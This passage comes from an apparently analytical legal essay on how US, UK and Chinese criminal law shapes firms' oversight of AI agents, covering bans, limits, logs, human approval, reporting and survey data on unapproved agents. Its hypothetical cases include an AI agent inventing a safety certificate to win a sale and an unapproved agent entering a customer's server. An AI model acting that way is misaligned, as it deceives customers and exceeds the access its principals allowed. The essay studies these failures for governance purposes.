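A general ban on unapproved AI agents is easy to write, but in the United States it would not prevent a conviction, just as Hilton's instructions to its purchasing agent did not. A British jury might find an unenforced ban inadequate, as one found Skansen's general policies on honesty. In China, the ban could be the firm's best evidence against liability, as Nestlé's written prohibitions were.

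Whether a ban works probably depends on whether the firm enforces it with software. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organizations. Leaders at 26 of them described unapproved use of AI as common, and it continued after organizations introduced approved tools. The one organization that had seen none credited its early and comprehensive blocking of other tools. This is thin evidence because it is one organization's account of its own success, but blocking does stop employees who would ignore a written ban.

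### Limits and instructions

Limits on what an AI agent can open, send or spend carry the least legal risk of the eight measures. They can prevent crimes, and they create little evidence that prosecutors could use against the firm. An American firm with limits has fewer crimes to answer for and a better compliance program to show prosecutors. In the UK, limits help a firm prove that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, and a cap on total spending could stop an employee from using an AI agent to pay a bribe in many small amounts. British law gives a firm much less reason to keep AI agents out of other people's computers, because computer misuse is not one of the crimes a firm must prevent. China's May 2026 opinions call for limits on AI agents' authority, but a firm without limits would usually escape conviction if its leaders knew nothing about the crime.

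A firm can also prohibit employees from giving an agent only a goal, such as "close twenty contracts by Friday", and require them to say which methods are off limits. In the United States and the UK, however, this rule makes the firm easier to convict, because detailed instructions are better evidence against the employee and so against the firm. Prosecutors could criticize a firm for lacking the rule, but only once they had an underlying crime.

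The firm can avoid most of this problem by automatically adding its own text to every instruction, such as a ban on safety claims that the product documents don't support. One sentence of this kind stopped the inflated trades in the coffee simulation. This safeguard doesn't depend on the employee's honesty, provided the employee can't remove the text. In China, a staff handbook that bans false claims might protect the firm just as well in court, even if no AI agent ever received the ban.

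### Logs, testing and human approval

The law firm Venable warns in *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* that lawyers and investigators can use an AI agent's records to reconstruct what a company did. Its patent-law examples include audit trails showing that staff skipped a legal review, and prompts telling an agent to copy a competitor's features. Similar records could help prove fraud.

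American and British firms have strong reasons to keep logs of what their AI agents do. A US firm needs them to work out what it has to disclose, and a UK firm needs them to prove that its procedures operated in practice. A Chinese firm mainly needs a record of what its leaders decided and knew. Logs of an AI agent's emails add little to that record unless they show that a leader received a warning.

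Keeping everything forever is also risky. According to the DRCF, the UK's data protection regulator requires traceable logs, but organizations must also limit personal data to what they need for a specific purpose. A firm should therefore decide in advance how long to keep customers' conversations, and it must stop deleting them once it expects an investigation.

Testing an AI agent on invented customers is legally safer than reading its real emails, because a lie to an invented customer has no victim. But if the agent lies in the test and a manager deploys it anyway, prosecutors could use the result as evidence of what the manager knew. In the United States and the UK, monitoring real emails can earn a firm more credit than testing, since it can uncover crimes and show that the firm's controls are working. In China, monitoring earns little credit and can add to the risk, because an employee's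 crime could become the firm's if the person in charge reads a report of false claims and lets them continue.

Requiring human approval restores a person who can refuse a dishonest order. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that people struggle to supervise agents that work at superhuman speed and scale, and that supervision can undermine the main reason for using them, which is that they work on their own. So a firm would have to reserve approval for a few consequential acts, such as making a safety claim, sending a large payment or using a new password.

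The approver's rank matters more in the UK and China than in the United States. In the United States, the firm is guilty if an approver of any rank knowingly lets a false statement through to win a sale. In the UK, the firm loses its procedures defense if a senior manager does this, and in China a senior manager's approval could count as the firm's own decision. The UK and Chinese rules therefore give a firm a reason to choose a junior approver, but this is sensible only if that person can refuse the sales director.

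### Investigating and reporting

The US promise not to charge a qualifying firm is the strongest reward any of the three countries offers for finding a crime. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) adds that some reports to other agencies may still earn credit, which could help a firm that went to its usual regulator first. A British firm that reports can normally expect to negotiate a settlement, but only for certain economic crimes.

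A firm in China has no comparable promise to rely on. It still has a reason to investigate, because leaders who stop the conduct and discipline the employee can show that they did not tolerate it. It has less reason to tell the authorities.

These rewards matter only if there may be a crime to report. When an AI agent invents a claim and nobody at the firm knows, the firm has no fraud to disclose, so even the generous American policy does not reward it for investigating. A firm may still investigate if it cannot tell in advance whether it is dealing with Case 1 or Case 3.

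### A memo or a reviewer

Suppose a firm can either send staff a memo banning false claims or pay someone to check what its AI agents tell customers. A salesperson then orders the lie about the safety certificate, as in Case 1.

In the United States, the firm is guilty whether it writes the memo or hires the reviewer, but the reviewer might find the lie in time for the firm to report it and avoid charges. In the UK, a firm with only the memo would probably be convicted, while one with a reviewer would have a fair chance of proving its defense. In China, the memo would very probably be enough to avoid conviction. The reviewer would cost more and might tell the leadership something it would be safer not to know. Of the three systems, Chinese criminal law therefore gives the firm the most reason to write the memo and the least to hire the reviewer.

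KESQ's *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies* (2026), a syndicated article, also reports that 91% of executives said their organizations had policies on AI. These figures reflect executives' impressions, not counts of violations, but together they suggest that many policies exist without controlling much. In a British trial, evidence that executives knew staff were ignoring the policy would badly damage the firm's defense. In China it might not matter, unless the court looked at how the firm operated in practice, as Li Hong recommends, or decided that the leaders had tolerated the crime.

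American and British firms can also settle for oversight that exists only on paper. The US rewards for detection matter little to a firm that expects prosecutors to ignore corporate fraud. A British firm may doubt that a jury will ever examine its procedures, because no prosecution for failing to prevent fraud has become public.

### The four cases

The next table gives the firm's likely criminal liability in each case and the measure that would probably have changed events most.

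| Case | United States | United Kingdom | China | Most useful measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The salesperson orders the lie | Guilty | Guilty unless its procedures were reasonable | Very probably not guilty if it had banned false claims | Approval of safety claims by someone outside the sales team |
| 2. The salesperson sets a target and avoids checking | Probably not guilty | Probably not guilty, but arguable | Almost certainly not guilty | Automatic text in every instruction banning unsupported claims |
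| 3. The AI agent invents the certificate | Not guilty of fraud | Not guilty of fraud, but perhaps of misleading marketing | Not guilty of fraud | Approval of safety claims, even by the salesperson |
| 4. An unapproved AI agent enters a customer's server | Probably not guilty | Very probably not guilty | Very probably not guilty | A technical block on unapproved AI agents |

Cases 1 and 3 need almost the same measure, but with different approvers. The salesperson in Case 3 is honest and would probably remove the invented certificate after reading the email. The salesperson in Case 1 would approve the lie, so someone else has to do the checking.

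The automatic text in Case 2 is less certain to work, because the AI agent in Case 3 had similar instructions and still invented the certificate. The text comes first in Case 2 because the target creates the pressure to lie, and the salesperson has said nothing to counter that pressure.

In Case 4, the firm needed its email and database systems to reject any connection it had not approved. It also should not have stored passwords where software could find them. Limits on approved AI agents would not have helped, because the firm did not know about this one, and a written ban would not have stopped it.

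The firm faces a likely conviction only in Case 1, and only in the United States and the UK. It still has a reason to oversee its AI agents, because it has to choose its controls before it knows which case will occur. If one salesperson in a hundred would order a lie, a firm with 500 salespeople should expect five of them to do so. The controls it adopts because of those five will also catch some of the errors in Case 3, which criminal law gives it almost no separate reason to prepare for.

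### One firm in all three countries

A multinational whose offices share the same AI agents and customer database would find it hard to keep paying for reviewers in London and New York while relying on a handbook in Shanghai. A salesperson in Shanghai can use the shared systems to deceive a customer in Leeds, and the British fraud offense applies when the victim's loss occurs in the UK. American wire fraud law can similarly cover a false email sent from abroad to a customer in the United States.

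Such a firm has good reason to begin with technical limits on every AI agent, because they prevent harm and add little legal risk in any jurisdiction. Next it could block unapproved AI agents, add standard text to instructions, and require independent approval for a short list of claims and payments. The written ban is still worth having because it can help the firm in a Chinese court and employees can learn from it what the technical controls are for.

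The firm should keep logs only if it has decided who will read them and who must act on them, because otherwise it would be collecting evidence against itself. For example, it could require whoever finds a false safety claim to suspend the AI agent that day, and require the legal department to record within a week what the firm did about it.

Reporting is the hardest part to coordinate. A US declination does not bind British prosecutors, who can read about it when the Department of Justice publishes it. A firm that plans to report in the US should therefore prepare to report in the UK at about the same time. It also has to check where its logs are stored, because China's 2021 Data Security Law prohibits giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval. A firm that keeps the logs of its American and British sales in Shanghai could be unable to cooperate fully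 with prosecutors in either country.

### What firms do now

Official British figures suggest that most firms have made little progress in overseeing AI. The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) covered 4,450 businesses between October 2025 and January 2026. Of those using AI, 17% had no policy on it. Formal written policies were more common in large businesses, at 56%, but many still lacked one, even though it would be the easiest document to produce.

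Practical controls are rarer than policies. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that only 24% of businesses using, adopting or considering AI had security practices for its risks. Some of these businesses had not started using AI, so the share among actual users may be higher. Across all businesses, 73% restricted administrator rights but only 30% monitored users. This difference fits the legal advantage of limits over monitoring, but limits are also simpler to set up, so it is weak evidence of criminal law's influence.

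Governments have trouble keeping registers of their AI uses too. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites a 2024 review by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that only 5 of 20 federal agencies had comprehensive data on each use.

The evidence on unapproved AI agents conflicts. In Australian interviews between December 2025 and April 2026, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues heard about widespread use of public chat tools but found no evidence of unapproved AI agents. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026, and 82% said their organizations had discovered previously unknown AI agents in the past year. In the same survey, 68% were highly confident that they could see what AI agents they had.

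The difference may be partly real, because infrastructure operators work under strict rules. It may also reflect who wrote the questions and who answered them. A company that sells tools for discovering AI agents paid for the Alliance's survey and helped write its questions. The survey's respondents may have counted small automations that colleagues built openly but never reported to the security team, while the Australian leaders could describe only what they had noticed. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) says that earlier research found that organizations underestimate how much unapproved software they have. The Australian result is therefore weak evidence that unapproved AI agents were absent, and the 82% is probably too high for an ordinary firm.

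Even when firms know about an AI agent, few automatically block it from exceeding its scope. In the Alliance's survey, 38% said that an agent exceeding its scope needed human approval, 24% said their firm logged the action and 11% said their firm blocked it. An American or British firm that logs these actions but neither blocks them nor reads the logs is in the worst position, because the harm continues while evidence of it accumulates.

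EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports the most recent figures, from a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders by the accounting firm EY and Oxford Economics. Only 6% said they could monitor what most or all of their AI agents did, detect problems and recover from them. Yet 41% let AI agents make or approve material business decisions, and 19% let them sign and carry out contracts.

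Among organizations that had seen an AI agent act incorrectly, 77% of those with the full set of controls said they had stopped every such action from taking effect, compared with 62% of the others. The group with full controls included only about 100 organizations, which judged their own success. They were also more willing to let AI agents handle financial transactions without prior approval (54%, compared with 33%). Like Shavell's careful drivers, who may still drive more, firms with better controls may still give their AI agents more to do.

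### Reasons that do not depend on criminal law

A firm may control its AI agents because it fears losing money, even without the threat of prosecution. *Governing at Machine Speed* cites a March 2026 survey by EY and a partner in which 64% of companies with at least $1 billion in revenue reported losing more than $1 million to AI failures in 2025. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 65% of respondents reported an incident involving an AI agent in the past year, and 35% of that group reported financial losses.

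For most businesses, security losses are a much weaker incentive. In the British government's survey, the median business that had suffered a cyber breach or attack reported that its worst one cost nothing, and only about 5% reported a cost above £4,000. Most of these incidents were phishing attempts by outsiders, so the survey does not measure what a misbehaving AI agent would cost. But a small firm that has never lost much to a security problem may not expect to lose much to an AI agent either.

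Security losses also encourage only some kinds of oversight. They give a firm a reason to stop an AI agent from leaking its data or paying the wrong supplier, but not from telling a lie that wins a contract. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five allied agencies issued guidance that lists risks including excessive privileges, poor configuration and unclear accountability (Mills, 2026, *Enterprise AI Agents Expand Despite Security Risks*). A firm that followed such guidance would do much to prevent Case 4, but could still leave the salesperson in Case 1 free to lie.

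Civil liability covers more of the gap, because a customer can often recover money without proving that anyone meant to deceive. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. Venable notes that a company can become bound by an unauthorized act if it learns the important facts and then accepts the benefits. A firm that discovers the invented certificate in Case 3 and keeps the customer's money would therefore have a weak defense.

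But the passenger won only about C$800, including interest and fees. Few people would sue over that sum, and a firm could easily treat such claims as a cost of doing business. Large business customers have more to gain from suing, and they can also set conditions before they buy. Lewis Silkin, a British law firm, reports that many large corporate buyers now ban their suppliers from using AI agents at all, which gives a supplier an immediate reason to keep a register. Lewis Silkin criticizes these bans for covering even an AI agent that schedules the supplier's own work and never handles the buyer's data. A ban that broad may also tempt the supplier's staff to hide harmless uses, which would make the register less accurate.

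The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, puts the most direct pressure on firms that sell to the public in the UK. In its March 2026 guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, the CMA tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company built it. It says they should test the agent before use, have a person regularly check its decisions, and fix problems quickly. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, so a company with £100 million in turnover could face a £10 million fine, about as much as Ultra Electronics paid for failing to prevent bribery.

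Consumer law would give a firm a reason to prevent what happens in Case 3, while fraud law gives it almost none. Consumer law would not cover the firm in the test cases when it sells to other businesses, although the separate offense of misleading marketing might apply. If the firm sold the same software to households, the CMA's guidance would probably affect how it handles AI errors more than corporate fraud law would.

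Firms in regulated industries have further reasons to oversee their AI agents. The Financial Conduct Authority already requires financial firms that use AI agents to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Bank of England and its banking supervisor have made AI a supervisory priority for 2026, according to JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services*. A supervisor can ask a bank about its AI agents without suspecting a crime, so the bank cannot assume that its use of them will go unexamined.

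Even so, financial firms and their regulators disagree about who is responsible for AI. In *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026), 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated firm, but only 18% of financial firms did. Firms more often wanted to decide case by case. A bank that expects to share the blame with its software supplier may spend less on oversight than its regulator thinks it should.

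Commercial caution also explains some oversight. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), which accompanied its guidance, the CMA found that businesses were mostly using AI agents for narrow tasks and often passed cases to a human. They did so before the guidance appeared and before any known prosecution for failing to prevent fraud. They may have been cautious because they distrusted the technology. If so, they could loosen their controls as it becomes more reliable.

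Criminal law probably adds most when a lie makes the firm money and the customer is unlikely to discover it, because these other pressures are weakest then. The firm's security team has no loss to investigate, the customer doesn't know to sue, and the regulator receives no complaint. In the United States and the UK, the prospect of a conviction gives the firm a reason to look for such lies itself, if it thinks a whistleblower or an investigator might find them first.
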